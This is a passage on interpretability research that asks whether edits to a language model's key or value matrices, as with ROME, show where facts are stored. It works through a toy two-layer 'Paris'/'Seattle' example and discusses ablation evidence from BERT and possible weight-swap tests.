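An edit can succeed without changing the stored fact, as a two-layer example shows. The example uses the three-token vocabulary from earlier, with rows $(2,0)$ for "Paris", $(0,2)$ for "Seattle" and $(1,1)$ for "the". For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the first layer adds $(2,0)$ to an otherwise empty residual stream, so the scores are 4, 0 and 2, and the model predicts "Paris". The second layer adds nothing, because one of its cells, with the value $(0,3)$, is inactive on this prompt, and the other has a coefficient of 1 but the value $(0,0)$.

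- **Key edit.** A change to the first cell's key raises its coefficient from 0 to 1. The layer now adds $(0,3)$.
- **Value edit.** A change to the second cell's value from $(0,0)$ to $(0,3)$ has the same effect.

Either way, the residual stream becomes $(2,3)$, the scores become 4, 6 and 5, and the model predicts "Seattle". The first layer still adds $(2,0)$, and undoing the edit would restore "Paris". Neither the key nor the value that changed had contributed to the original answer.

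ROME's equation also has an exact solution even for a matrix of zeros, because the update only adds the difference between the target output and the layer's current output. Such an edit requires an activation vector that distinguishes the subject and a way for the layer's output to affect the answer, but the matrix does not have to contain the old fact.

The comparisons of key and value edits are therefore weak evidence of where facts are stored. Qiu and colleagues could edit facts through either matrix, and Yang and colleagues through nearly any module they tried. If a successful edit revealed where a fact was stored, each fact would have to be in the keys, the values and the attention layers at once. Better paraphrase scores for key edits show that changing keys can be an effective way to override an answer, but not that the keys stored the fact.

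### Evidence for storage

To establish that a component stores a fact, researchers need to show that the model depends on that component to recall the original fact. The most direct test is to remove the component without training a new answer, then check whether the model can still recall the fact. If the component stores the fact, the model should also fail on paraphrases, aliases and indirect questions, and brief retraining on other facts should not restore its recall. Removing randomly chosen cells that are equally active should do much less harm.

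Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations from BERT. For birthplaces, they took the 20 cells that recurred most often among the facts and set their values to zero. BERT's perplexity on birthplaces, which rises as the model gives the right answers less probability, went from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. For work locations, the increases were 141% and 10%. The effects were selective, but a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.07%, so BERT had barely learned most of the birthplaces before the edit. The test also removed cells shared by many facts, so it shows more about how the model handles a relation than about where it stores one person's birthplace.

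Removing a component can wrongly suggest that it stores a fact, or fail to reveal that it does. Adding noise to the subject's vectors also abolishes recall, but only because it obscures which subject the prompt is about. A cell that passes on the subject's identity could be just as necessary without storing any of the subject's properties, so the subject's other facts need to survive the removal to show that the cell stores this one. If two layers each add $(2,0)$ for "Paris", removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged although both store the answer, so a researcher would have to remove both to see the effect. Restoring a component is just as ambiguous. After unlearning, restoring the original values had little effect because the coefficients were still different.

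Even a perfect removal test cannot distinguish the role of a key from that of its value. A cell contributes $c_i v_i$, so setting the coefficient $c_i$ to zero has exactly the same effect on the model as setting the value $v_i$ to zero.

Extending the weight swaps of Nief and colleagues to single matrices could separate them. The test would need two copies of a model, one that has learned an invented landmark is in Greece and one that has learned it is in Spain. If swapping either matrix alone left the answer unchanged but swapping both changed it, the fact would depend on the two together. Testing facts from pretraining this way would mean pretraining a model twice on data that differ only in those facts, which is affordable only for small models.
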